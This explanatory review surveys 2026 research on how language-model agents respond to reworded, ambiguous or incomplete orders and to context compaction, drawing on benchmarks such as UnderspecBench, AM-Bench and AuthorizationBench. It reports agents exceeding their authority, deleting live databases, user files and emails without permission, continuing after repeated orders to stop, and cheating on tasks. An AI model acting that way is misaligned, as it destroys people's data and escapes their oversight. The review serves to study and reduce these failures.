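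Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of the reported sensitivity came from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which varied the instructions and answer format but not the questions. Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, without having it write one. If a template leads the model to phrase its answer differently, those probabilities may not show which option it would choose.

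On ARC, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under this method ranged from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 28 points. It fell to 0.5 points when another language model judged the written answers by their meaning. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for this second method, but twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points, so the intended range was probably 1.7 points. Scoring by fixed rules worked well on mathematics, where the software could recognise equivalent expressions.

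Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to rewording than researchers had believed. They are right about average accuracy, but individual answers still changed in their human check. People judged the answers given under each of 12 prompt templates to 50 questions from each benchmark. The verdict was the same for every template on 73% of the questions overall, but on only 52% of those from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

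Averages can hide these changes. If a model answers questions 1 to 80 correctly with one wording and questions 11 to 90 with another, it scores 80 both times, even though 20 results have changed.

Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern with scoring suited to each task, such as checking whether mathematical answers were equivalent. They tested about 20 models on each benchmark, without extended reasoning, and rewrote the questions themselves. For the typical model, the result depended on the wording for 55% of TruthfulQA questions and for 20–24% of both mathematics problems and requests to use a software tool, which are closer to what agents do. Some of these changes are due to chance, because even at temperature 0 repeated runs of one wording differed in up to 4.9% of cases, but different wordings differed in up to 16.4%.

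### Rewording orders to agents

Researchers can avoid much of the scoring problem by counting what agents do. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents a folder of public-service records, such as those for assembling a college's course catalogue, and up to 50 turns to read and write files. One prompt was only "Do what you want." In a side experiment, they gave two small models rewordings of this prompt, such as "Do whatever you would like to do." and "It is entirely up to you what you do."

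With the course catalogue, Qwen2.5 7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under one of those rewordings, and in all under the other. Each rewording had ten runs, so the difference between them is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, that figure is based on the agents' written reasoning rather than their actions. The agents had no way to ask anyone a question, so the researchers' software searched that reasoning for phrases that expressed a need for instructions. The software could miss the same need expressed in other words, which is the kind of scoring error that Hua and colleagues described.

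The work the agents produced is better evidence. Qwen created a file or set itself a task in none of its runs under the first rewording and in half of them under the second. In a scenario about a city budget, Llama 3.1 8B did so in 53% of runs under the original prompt and in 80–100% under the two rewordings. But when Kozachek and Srivastava repeated that scenario with the original prompt, Llama's rate was 100%, so the rewording may have had nothing to do with the increase.

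Some behaviour stayed the same under every rewording. When Llama wrote files, they contained only generic text, and Qwen never wrote files like that. The prompts were deliberately vague, so small changes in wording probably had more effect than they would have on a definite task.

In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) took 226 household instructions from the text game ALFWorld and made 6,554 rewordings of 29 types. Instead of "put a book in sidetable", an agent might receive "could you put a book in the sidetable?" or "put a novel in the end table". The game determines whether the agent has completed the task, so the wording of the agent's replies cannot affect the score.

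Every agent did worse, with success rates falling by 21% to 52% of their original values. The largest model, Mistral Small 3 (24 billion parameters), fell from 80.7% to 63.8%. The best agent on the original instructions, which had only 7 billion parameters but had trained on the game through reinforcement learning, fell from 95.8% to 61.8% and lost most of its lead over the larger models.

Phrasing orders as polite requests did little harm to agents' performance. Questions and hints did more harm, though a hint such as "the sidetable is currently missing a book" also requires the listener to infer that it is an order. Replacing the names of objects with synonyms caused most of the loss in performance.

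The trained agents could generally interpret the synonyms but often didn't take the objects they referred to. When Kim and colleagues showed the 7-billion-parameter models a list of all the game's object labels, the models matched a synonym to the right label nearly 80% of the time. During the game, the agents took the right object at only 20–56% of the steps at which it was visible if the instruction used a synonym, compared with more than 90% if it used the game's own label.

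Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to what the agent can't see. An agent looking for a "novel" may find a "book", but an object labelled "novel" could still be in a drawer it hasn't opened. The agents had also trained only on instructions that used the game's labels, so they had learned to wait for an exact match.

The researchers wrote a program that compares the words in the order with the labels the agent has seen so far. Once a better match seems unlikely to turn up, the program replaces the synonym with the closest label. This raised the best agent's success rate on the reworded instructions from 61.8% to 77.4% without retraining.

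A harness can also make an agent sensitive to wording when the underlying model isn't. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the harness tracked which steps of a job were finished and blocked requests to repeat them. With the original phrasings, this raised the success rate from about 30% to 98%. When the researchers reworded the requests, the harness's matching rules sometimes misclassified an unfinished step as complete or not yet allowed, and the agent skipped the step as a result. An agent that read the same request in the plain transcript understood it correctly.

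### A model as a function

To study why a model might respond differently to two equivalent sentences, Liu and Chu (2026) treat the model as a mathematical function in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*. At each layer, the model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, h. This list is like a position on a map, and the logarithm of the next token's probability is like the height of the ground there. Two wordings, h_0 and h_1, are two positions, and sensitivity is the difference in height between them.

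If the ground between the two positions is close to an even slope, the difference is approximately

log p(h_1) − log p(h_0) ≈ g · (h_1 − h_0)

Here g is the gradient, which gives the steepness in each direction. This approximation is a first-order Taylor expansion. The height changes most if the step from h_0 to h_1 goes straight uphill or downhill, so the difference can be no larger than the steepness multiplied by the distance:

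|log p(h_1) − log p(h_0)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h_1 − h_0‖

If the steepness is 0.05 and the distance is 2, the logarithm of a token's probability can change by at most 0.1, so a probability of 50% could fall to about 45%. At a distance of 40, the limit is 2, and the same probability could fall to about 7%.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The slope became gentler, but the distance multiplied by the slope still increased. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier that moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together through most of its layers. They argue that language models lack this clustering and so have to learn to handle each wording separately.

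The argument has gaps, because a high limit allows a large change but does not cause one, and the approximation is reliable only over short distances. The comparison with the image classifier is also uneven, since Liu and Chu scaled the image representations, but not the language models', to a standard length before measuring distances.

Their intervention is better evidence, because the model became less sensitive to wording when they forced the representations of two prompts to match at one layer. All the models had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

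The account may also explain why rewording changes what agents do for only a minority of requests. A small shift in probability can change which action is most likely when an agent gives "delete" 52% and "repair" 48%, but not when it gives one action 95%.

### Which models and tasks still show it

Larger commercial models vary more in their sensitivity to typing errors and rewording than their overall ability would suggest. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests. These are the average losses in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful change of each kind:

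| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.32 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 0.00 |

Typing errors did more damage than rewording in every model. In Liu and Chu's small models, they also moved the internal representation further than synonyms did. GPT-5 may have lost so much from rewording partly because its setting allowed very little reasoning. Where losses were small, individual answers may still have changed, since gains and losses can cancel out. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings and may have made some questions clearer. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so they could not separate the effect of the wording from chance.

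More reasoning does not reliably make models less sensitive to wording. When Faghih and colleagues switched on the Qwen3 models' thinking mode, the share of school mathematics problems that the models got right under every wording rose faster than accuracy. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, average accuracy fell by 3 points, but the share of questions that the models got right under every wording fell by 10.9 points. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) examined models that score robots' performance against written instructions. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores less sensitive to wording and Claude Sonnet 4.6's more sensitive.

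*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of agents, covering 15 models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents answered research questions and handled customer requests for a simulated airline, with five rewordings of each task. The researchers divided accuracy on the rewordings by accuracy on the originals, so an agent that fell from 80% to 72% would score 0.9. Many models were still sensitive to wording, though the newest were generally modestly better. Most agents coped well with failed tool requests and rearranged data, so the models differed more in how they handled rewording than in how they handled those faults.

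An instruction's meaning sometimes seems to matter much more than its exact wording. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading models in simulated bargaining and sales, with instructions that ranged from forbidding manipulation to permitting it. The researchers worded each instruction in three ways and measured how much behaviour changed across that range with each wording. In each task, the largest change was only about 1.2 times the smallest.

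The evidence for paraphrase sensitivity is strongest in small models and in agents trained on a narrow set of phrasings. The best larger models lose little average accuracy when someone rewords a well-defined question, but anyone who needs an agent to carry out one particular order every time still has reason to test several wordings. The agent results also don't cover the current leading models, since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both have successors.

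The effect of rewording may also depend on the kind of order. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, gave Alibaba's Qwen-plus 11 versions of each of 12,000 instructions and found that instructions with higher average scores also had steadier scores. This is partly unavoidable, because scores could not exceed 100 and an average near the top leaves little room for variation. Many versions also added irrelevant facts or deliberate ambiguity, so they were not true paraphrases.

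In a follow-up test, Xie and colleagues had a program add technical terms and explicit directions to requests, which reduced the variation in scores on coding tasks by 40.7%. In one example, "Check the inputs" becomes "Validate function parameters". The original could mean checking the type of data or checking whether the values make sense, and the new wording no longer leaves that choice to the model.

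## What do agents do when an order is incomplete or ambiguous?

Some orders leave a choice open no matter how they are worded. In *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis*, Inguglia (2026) gave the same written task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each had to add 100 simulated black-hole signals to detector noise and count how many a search program could find. A signal counted as found if its signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was above 8. For a second run, Inguglia asked for signals with "SNR in [7,50]", a range that starts just below the threshold.

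Codex used the range as written and missed one signal, which came out at 7.97. Claude Code raised the lower bound to 8 and found all 100. Neither agent pointed out that the range extended below the detection threshold, or asked what the range was for. Signals too faint to count made little sense if Inguglia only wanted to check that the program worked, but they mattered most if the aim was to see how it performed near its threshold.

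Inguglia attributes the difference to an ambiguous instruction, not to an error by either agent. But the order did contain the number 7, so Claude Code's silence about the ambiguity is harder to defend than its guess. Anyone who saw only the two scores would think one search had gone slightly better, but the agents had run different experiments. Codex did ask for clarification earlier, at the start of the first run, when it asked whether to carry out the written task, summarise it or review it.

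### Goals, targets and limits

An instruction is underspecified if it still permits more than one course of action after the agent has considered everything in its context. This problem is separate from sensitivity to wording.

Suppose a manager tells an agent to "deal with the old backups". The goal is unclear, because the agent could delete, compress or move them. The target is unclear too if several folders hold backups of different ages. The order may also omit a limit, such as a rule against touching the finance team's backups.

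An agent can sometimes work out an unstated target by looking around, for instance if only one folder contains backups. It can often infer the goal from what the team did last month. An unstated limit is harder to discover, because nothing in the order shows that it is missing.

### Guessing the target

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured what agents do when an order is incomplete or ambiguous. Their test, UnderspecBench, covers 69 kinds of software and server maintenance job, such as deleting stale branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each job recreates a documented accident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool.

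The researchers wrote 32 versions of the order for each job, 2,208 orders in all. The versions combined four levels of clarity about the action, four levels of clarity about the target, and two levels of stakes. Descriptions of the target ranged from a full, unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several candidates. Low-stakes versions placed the job on a contained system, and high-stakes versions placed it on a shared one where a mistake would be irreversible and affect other people. The server, the tools and the correct action stayed the same across all 32 versions of a job.

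The agents ran without having to get permission for each command. Software then compared the system before and after. It recorded a wrong target if the agent had changed something other than the intended object, and excess scope if the agent had gone beyond the authorised area or used a broader command than the job needed. One run could count as both. These are the results as percentages of all runs:

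| Harness and model | Acted | Did only what was intended | Wrong target | Excess scope | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7 | 19.8 | 15.8 | 26.0 | 38.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4 | 21.4 | 13.1 | 24.9 | 44.5 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5 | 25.3 | 20.3 | 31.0 | 10.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1 | 15.5 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 31.8 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 1.7 |

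DeepSeek-v4 nearly always acted without asking for clarification, so it had the highest success rate and would rank first on a test that counted only finished jobs. For the same reason, it also had the highest rates of acting on the wrong target and of doing more than the order called for.

The abstract states that 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, but this counts only runs in which the agent acted. The share of all runs was 27.0–46.3%, which is still high for jobs of this kind.

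An unclear target caused the most mistakes. When the order named the target in full, agents did exactly what the user intended in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest description, they did so in only 8.6% and changed the wrong object in 75.1%. Making the action less clear had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%.

Some of this fall was unavoidable, since nobody can reliably pick the right object when "the old one" fits several. But the agents could have avoided the mistake of acting on such orders. They acted on 59.5% of orders with the vaguest target, compared with 70.9% of those with a fully named one.

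The stakes made almost no difference to how often agents acted, which was in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared ones. The kind of system did affect how far the damage spread. Excess scope was least common (14.4%) in jobs such as closing an issue on a team's task list. It was most common (77.2%) in jobs involving shared infrastructure and monitoring, where changing a setting on a shared control system can affect services outside the order.

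Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at PocketOS in which an agent acted on the wrong target. The agent was working on a task in the company's staging environment, which teams use to try out changes. Its instructions did not limit it to that environment, and it deleted the live database, which car-rental businesses relied on, along with the backups.

The agents asked more often as the target became less clear, but asking did not rise steadily as the intended action became vaguer. Haiku in Claude Code went from asking in 30.2% of runs to 63.1% at the third level of vagueness, then fell to 49.6% at the fourth. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent has an obvious question to ask when it can see four candidate folders, but nothing specific to ask about when the purpose is very vague.

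The harness also affected how often a model asked the user questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in OpenAI's own harness as in OpenCode, where it tended to describe a plan and stop. The researchers suspect that OpenAI's harness gives the model an explicit tool for asking.

At least two of these three models are small versions that developers market as fast and cheap. Larger models may guess less, but the benchmark has not yet tested any.

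### Missing or merely ambiguous

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, used newer models and studied missing and ambiguous information separately. For each of 48 computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions or transcribing audio, they wrote a complete order and six faulty versions. In each faulty version, the goal, the context or a limit was either missing or ambiguous. Context includes which files or sources to use, so it covers the unclear target.

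In a file-counting task, for example, the complete order asked for a precise line count. The ambiguous version asked for a suitable summary, and the version with a missing goal named the file without saying what to produce.

Five models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Z.ai ran each version in four harnesses, three times each, for a total of 20,160 runs. The researchers recorded whether the agent finished the intended task and whether it obeyed the limits in the complete order. These are the averages, in percent:

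| Fault in the order | Finished | Obeyed the limits | Both | Both, if users had answered questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Limit ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
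| Limit missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

The effect depended on which part of the order was unclear. Without a clear goal, agents mostly failed to finish. Without clear context, they used about 67,000 more tokens per run than with the complete order, perhaps because they had to find and compare possible sources. Without a clear limit, they finished as often as with the complete order but violated the limit.

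The zero in the last row comes from scoring agents against limits that nobody had told them about, a test no employee could reliably pass either. The 98.7% in the first row is more informative. When the order stated the limits, agents almost always kept to them, at least in tasks that lasted no more than five minutes.

The last column is an estimate, because nobody replied to the agents' questions during the experiment. Let J be 1 if a run succeeded and 0 if it failed, let C be 1 if the agent asked for information and 0 if it did not, and let F be the same agent's average success on the complete version of that task. The adjusted result for the run is

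J′ = (1 − C) × J + C × F

Runs in which the agent asks a question get the result it would probably have achieved with a complete order, and all other runs keep their own result. This probably overstates the results of runs with questions, because it assumes that the user supplies everything that was missing and that the agent then works as well as if it had known from the start.

Even on that assumption, questions would help mainly with missing goals, where success would rise by 24 points. Success would rise by only 3.2 points when limits were missing, because agents had no reason to suspect that a rule existed and so rarely asked about it. If their questions about limits were spread over tasks of average difficulty, that gain means they asked in only about 4% of those runs.

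The two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, had the highest success rates of the five models with complete orders but came fourth and fifth with faulty ones. The effect of the harness depended on the model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised the success rate of DeepSeek's larger model by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. Agents asked questions in 26.6% of runs in NullClaw, compared with about 9–11% in the other three harnesses.

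Faulty orders also made results inconsistent. In the Codex harness, agents succeeded at least once in three tries on 36.1% of the faulty orders but succeeded all three times on only 9.7%.

### Requirements that arrive late

People often leave something out because they don't yet know that it matters. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report. They picked out 203 cases in which the user rephrased a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of them, the final question contained information that the first lacked, most often the scope, such as a period or place, and a precise technical term.

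Wen and colleagues then removed such details from existing test questions. In one question about strokes, they changed "NSAIDs" to "pain relievers" and "COX-2 inhibitors" to "enzyme inhibitors". They gave both versions of each question to three agents, built on the small models DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch and on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and scored the answers against the original question.

Scores usually fell when the question left out the scope or a technical term, and fell less when it left out only a preference about the answer's form. In the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the cited sources still supported the text about as well as before. The agents had written well-sourced reports on somewhat different questions, so a reader who checked every citation would not find the problem.

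Most of the time, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on without asking. In three of the four comparisons, those answers lost more quality than answers where the agent showed no sign of noticing. This doesn't prove that stating assumptions does harm, since agents may notice only large gaps. When an agent states its assumption, the user can at least see what to correct.

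However, correcting an agent after it has answered can be difficult. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and colleagues (2025) gave models a task's requirements a piece at a time. The models tended to commit to a solution before they had all the requirements, and then failed to recover as the rest arrived. Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, but the likely cause remains. The early attempt stays in the context, and wrong drafts there lower the accuracy of many thinking models too.

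A user can get around this by starting a new session with all the requirements in one message. That works for a report, but less well when an agent has already acted on its first guess, because the old session's changes to the files remain.

### Exceeding authority

An agent can also understand what a user wants and still do something the user never authorised. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to find out why some code won't compile and suggests looking at a forum. The agent finds the right answer, but it does so by posting the programmer's confidential code on the forum under the programmer's name, which the suggestion to look there didn't authorise.

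In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test called AuthorizationBench from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped its authorization. They expanded these cases into 286 tasks in areas such as office work, travel and finance. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, attempted every task in three harnesses, at low and high reasoning effort.

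The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for Z.ai's GLM 5.3. The tasks recreate situations in which agents have already gone wrong, and the researchers deliberately left the unauthorised route open. Ordinary work should present fewer such opportunities to overstep, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. However, the researchers checked only for kinds of overstepping they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

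Agents that completed more tasks did not necessarily overstep less. GLM 5.3 finished about 95% of its tasks but had some of the highest rates of overstepping. Overall, the rate was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high effort (19.1%).

The threat of direct harm also did little to stop agents from overstepping. The researchers wrote 91 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the unauthorised action threatened someone's safety or privacy in one task but not the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs with such a threat and 20.8% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. This fits UnderspecBench's finding that higher stakes barely made agents more cautious.

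In another set of pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as an old note in the agent's memory or a message from a colleague (23.5%), than when an attacker had planted malicious text (17.6%). Developers have trained models to resist malicious instructions, which may be why harmless-looking ones led agents to overstep more often.

Agents could ask a simulated user questions, and the user answered them and refused any proposal that went beyond the order. Agents asked before finishing in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. It may still come partly from the tasks themselves, because an agent is more likely to ask when the boundary is easy to see. But the simulated user's refusals are also a plausible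 reason why asking would help.

### When the order was clear

Some of the most destructive mistakes have followed orders with no obvious gap. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a single Reddit post that is no longer online. The fullest account is in InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian news item based on TechRadar's coverage.

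The developer was repairing software that analyses past prices of stock options. Claude Code had orders to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first 10 of the 11 repairs went well. The last involved rebuilding the test copy, which meant clearing out the old one first.

That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to folders elsewhere on the computer, in this case to the developer's live files. Deleting a junction removes only the pointer, but deleting what appears inside it removes the real files. Claude Code treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted their contents. It deleted about 55,550 files, of which only about 7,300 belonged to the old test copy.

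The damage also reached the project's Git repository, which stores earlier versions of files. Git could still list the names of thousands of files but no longer had their contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that other developers criticised the lack of a backup on another machine.

If the account is right, the user specified the goal, target and limit in this order, naming the test copy and telling the agent not to touch the originals. The agent was wrong about what the test copy contained, and it needed to check where the folders led. A habit of asking about unclear orders would not have helped, because the agent had no doubts to raise.

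Similar reports describe other ways that agents chose the wrong files to delete. Willison (2025) posted Claude's diagnosis of a cleanup in which Claude Code had listed three project folders for deletion and then added "~/", the user's entire home directory. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, a newer model mistook a home directory for a temporary backup. A user of OpenAI's forum complained in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* that Codex, told to delete unneeded files in one project folder, had removed 700 gigabytes from across the drive.

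In another forum report, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, the agent may have chosen the right folder. Its command passed through a chain of Windows programs, and the user's best explanation is that one of them dropped the folder's name. The last program then deleted the whole workspace.

These are users' own accounts, which can't establish how often such accidents happen, but they show that an agent can act on the wrong target even when the order is precise.

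### When is a question worth asking?

An agent that asked about every gap would be useless, since nearly every order has some. Suppose its best guess is right with probability q, a wrong guess costs L, a question costs c, and the answer would settle the matter. Asking is then better than guessing when

(1 − q) × L > c

Suppose an agent is 90% sure which of two folders to delete. If restoring a wrongly deleted folder would take eight hours, guessing wastes 48 minutes on average, so a one-minute question is well worth asking. If the agent is equally sure which colour to make a chart, and changing it would take two minutes, guessing wastes 12 seconds on average, and the user would rather not be asked.

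Agents in the tests departed from this rule in two ways. In UnderspecBench, they acted about as often when L was large as when it was small. The three research agents that Wen and colleagues studied often answered without noticing the gap, which amounts to treating q as 1.

Users can't always correct an agent's bad guess, because they may not notice it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (*Babysitting AI Agents*, 2026) surveyed 73 experienced users about how agents depart from what people expect. The failures the users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. In the Reddit posts the researchers collected, one person complained that supervising an agent took several times longer than doing the work alone.

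Developers can train agents to ask better questions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, start from the observation that an informative answer isn't always a useful one. If an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline, asking which airline the traveller prefers tells it something about the traveller but doesn't help it choose. Asking when the traveller has to arrive might. They define the value of a question as

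g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Here h is the conversation so far and z is the thing to ask about. Q is the agent's expected score if it asks about z first, and V is its expected score if it carries on without asking. To estimate the difference, g, the researchers ran the agent several times from the same point, with and without the question, and compared the average scores. A small separate program, the controller, learned to predict g, and the agent's model learned from the same runs. In use, the controller asks a question only if it predicts that g is positive.

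With Qwen3-4B, a small model, this method had the highest average score in all ten tests. In travel planning, it scored 63.7%, compared with 26.7% for the untrained model and 50.5% for the best rival method. The trained agent correctly judged whether a request lacked information in 84.0% of cases, up from 65.7%. Some other gains were tiny, such as in customer service for a telephone company, where the method scored 24.9% and ordinary reinforcement learning 24.2%. The trained agent clarified every missing point in only about 35% of the requests that lacked information.

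The same experiments offer a little evidence that needless questions do harm. With CLAM, a rival method, the agent asks or doesn't ask based on an estimate of how ambiguous the request is. CLAM raised the travel score from 26.7% to 46.2% but cut the score on a test called Telepathy from 49.1% to 20.3%. The paper doesn't explain that drop. In two other tests, training the agent to favour the most informative questions lowered its score slightly. The researchers suggest that the questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the work.

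All the users in these experiments were simulated and, unlike real people, never get bored or annoyed. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Some of those requests presumably deserved approval, but a person who approves nearly everything may have stopped reading them. Anthropic responded with a mode that asks less often.

The burden of answering questions grows with the number of agents. If each of 1,000 copies asked its manager one question an hour, the manager would have less than four seconds for each. The team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem avoided this by having its helpers ask a lead agent. A lead agent can decide who does which part of the job, but if the human didn't specify which backups to keep, the lead has to guess too.

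## What is lost when an agent summarises or hands over its work?

An agent can lose a clear, complete order partway through a job. On a long job, the harness has to replace the older history with something shorter, and if the replacement leaves out the order, the agent can no longer read it. Instructions that are still in the context can also lose their influence, but that is a separate problem. In tests from 2026, agents usually kept making progress after such a replacement but often lost the rules about how to do the job.

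### How compaction works

Engineers call this replacement "compaction". *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. The harness counts the tokens in the context after each model turn. When the count reaches a set limit, typically 90–95% of the window, the harness prompts the model to summarise the work so far. In OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents, the prompt covers what the agent has done, which files it is changing, what comes next, and any constraints from the user that should persist. The harness then starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The next time the context reaches the limit, the model writes a new summary from the old one and whatever has happened since.

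Reducing a history of 190,000 tokens to a summary of 3,000 removes more than 98% of the text. This can improve results. Xia and colleagues' Qwen3.5 search agent answered more questions correctly with summaries than without them. But OpenAI's Codex warns users that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate" (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, *Context Compaction Theory*, 2026).

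### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described an agent losing an order this way. The agent was OpenClaw, which is open-source, runs on the user's own computer and takes orders by chat message. It had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026). Yue then asked it to check a real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

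The agent started deleting emails without approval. Yue wrote "Do not do that" from a phone at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" a minute later and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept going, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it deleted or archived hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

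Yue thought the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction, but she wasn't certain that this fully explained what happened. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when another user suggested the agent might have had other instructions to be proactive, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. The lost instruction also can't explain why the agent carried on after three new orders to stop. Perhaps the harness didn't pass those messages to the model while its loop was running.

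In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation 100 times with GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The agent could list, read and delete emails, but it was told to suggest deletions, not make them. Once its context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it and sent a message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything. The agent never deleted emails before compaction, but did so afterwards in 30 sessions.

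The summary kept the order in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 and in 28 of the 75 where the order was lost, so losing it made deletions much more likely but far from certain. Repeating the order in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Repeating it may not have worked every time because a summary can also change the description of the job. In one session, the summary had changed "suggest deletions" to deleting promotional emails and spam.

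### Which instructions go missing

Compaction can remove rules without visibly harming the work. Salle and colleagues gave agents three kinds of long job: reproducing machine-learning papers, rebuilding a program they could run but whose code they couldn't read, and training small language models. The researchers varied the limit that triggered compaction between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest limit, the two GPT models in the main comparison compacted their contexts an average of 15 and 28 times per run.

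Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which both have windows of about a million tokens, scored nearly the same at every limit on the first two jobs. Scores on the third job varied too much to show whether the limit mattered. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000 tokens, was more sensitive to the limit, scoring 0.38 on reproducing papers at the lowest limit and about 0.60 at limits of 260,000 tokens or more.

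The program-rebuilding job had three rules against cheating: the agent had to write an original program, could not copy the existing one and could not use the internet. These rules appeared only in the first message, so after compaction the agent could see them only if its summary repeated them. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth left out 1.93 and the thirtieth left out 2.65, even though OpenCode's summary prompt includes an explicit instruction to list constraints.

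Salle and colleagues attribute the rise to each summary building on the last. Once a rule is missing from one summary, nothing puts it back into the next. Some of the rise may also come from a changing mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted most often, so it probably wrote a larger share of the later summaries, and it also left out the most rules, 2.73 per summary compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't be why they started.

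Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 specific instructions before a compaction. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It dropped 6.2% of feature requests, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work, such as pausing for review, and 36.8% of limits on what the agent could change.

An agent that forgets a feature request can often find the half-built feature in the code. If it forgets a prohibition, it usually has no such evidence, because nothing in a folder shows that the user wanted it left alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that models write summaries to help them continue the task, and a model can continue without knowing what it must not do. They call current benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goal stays fixed and most of the agent's progress is on disk.

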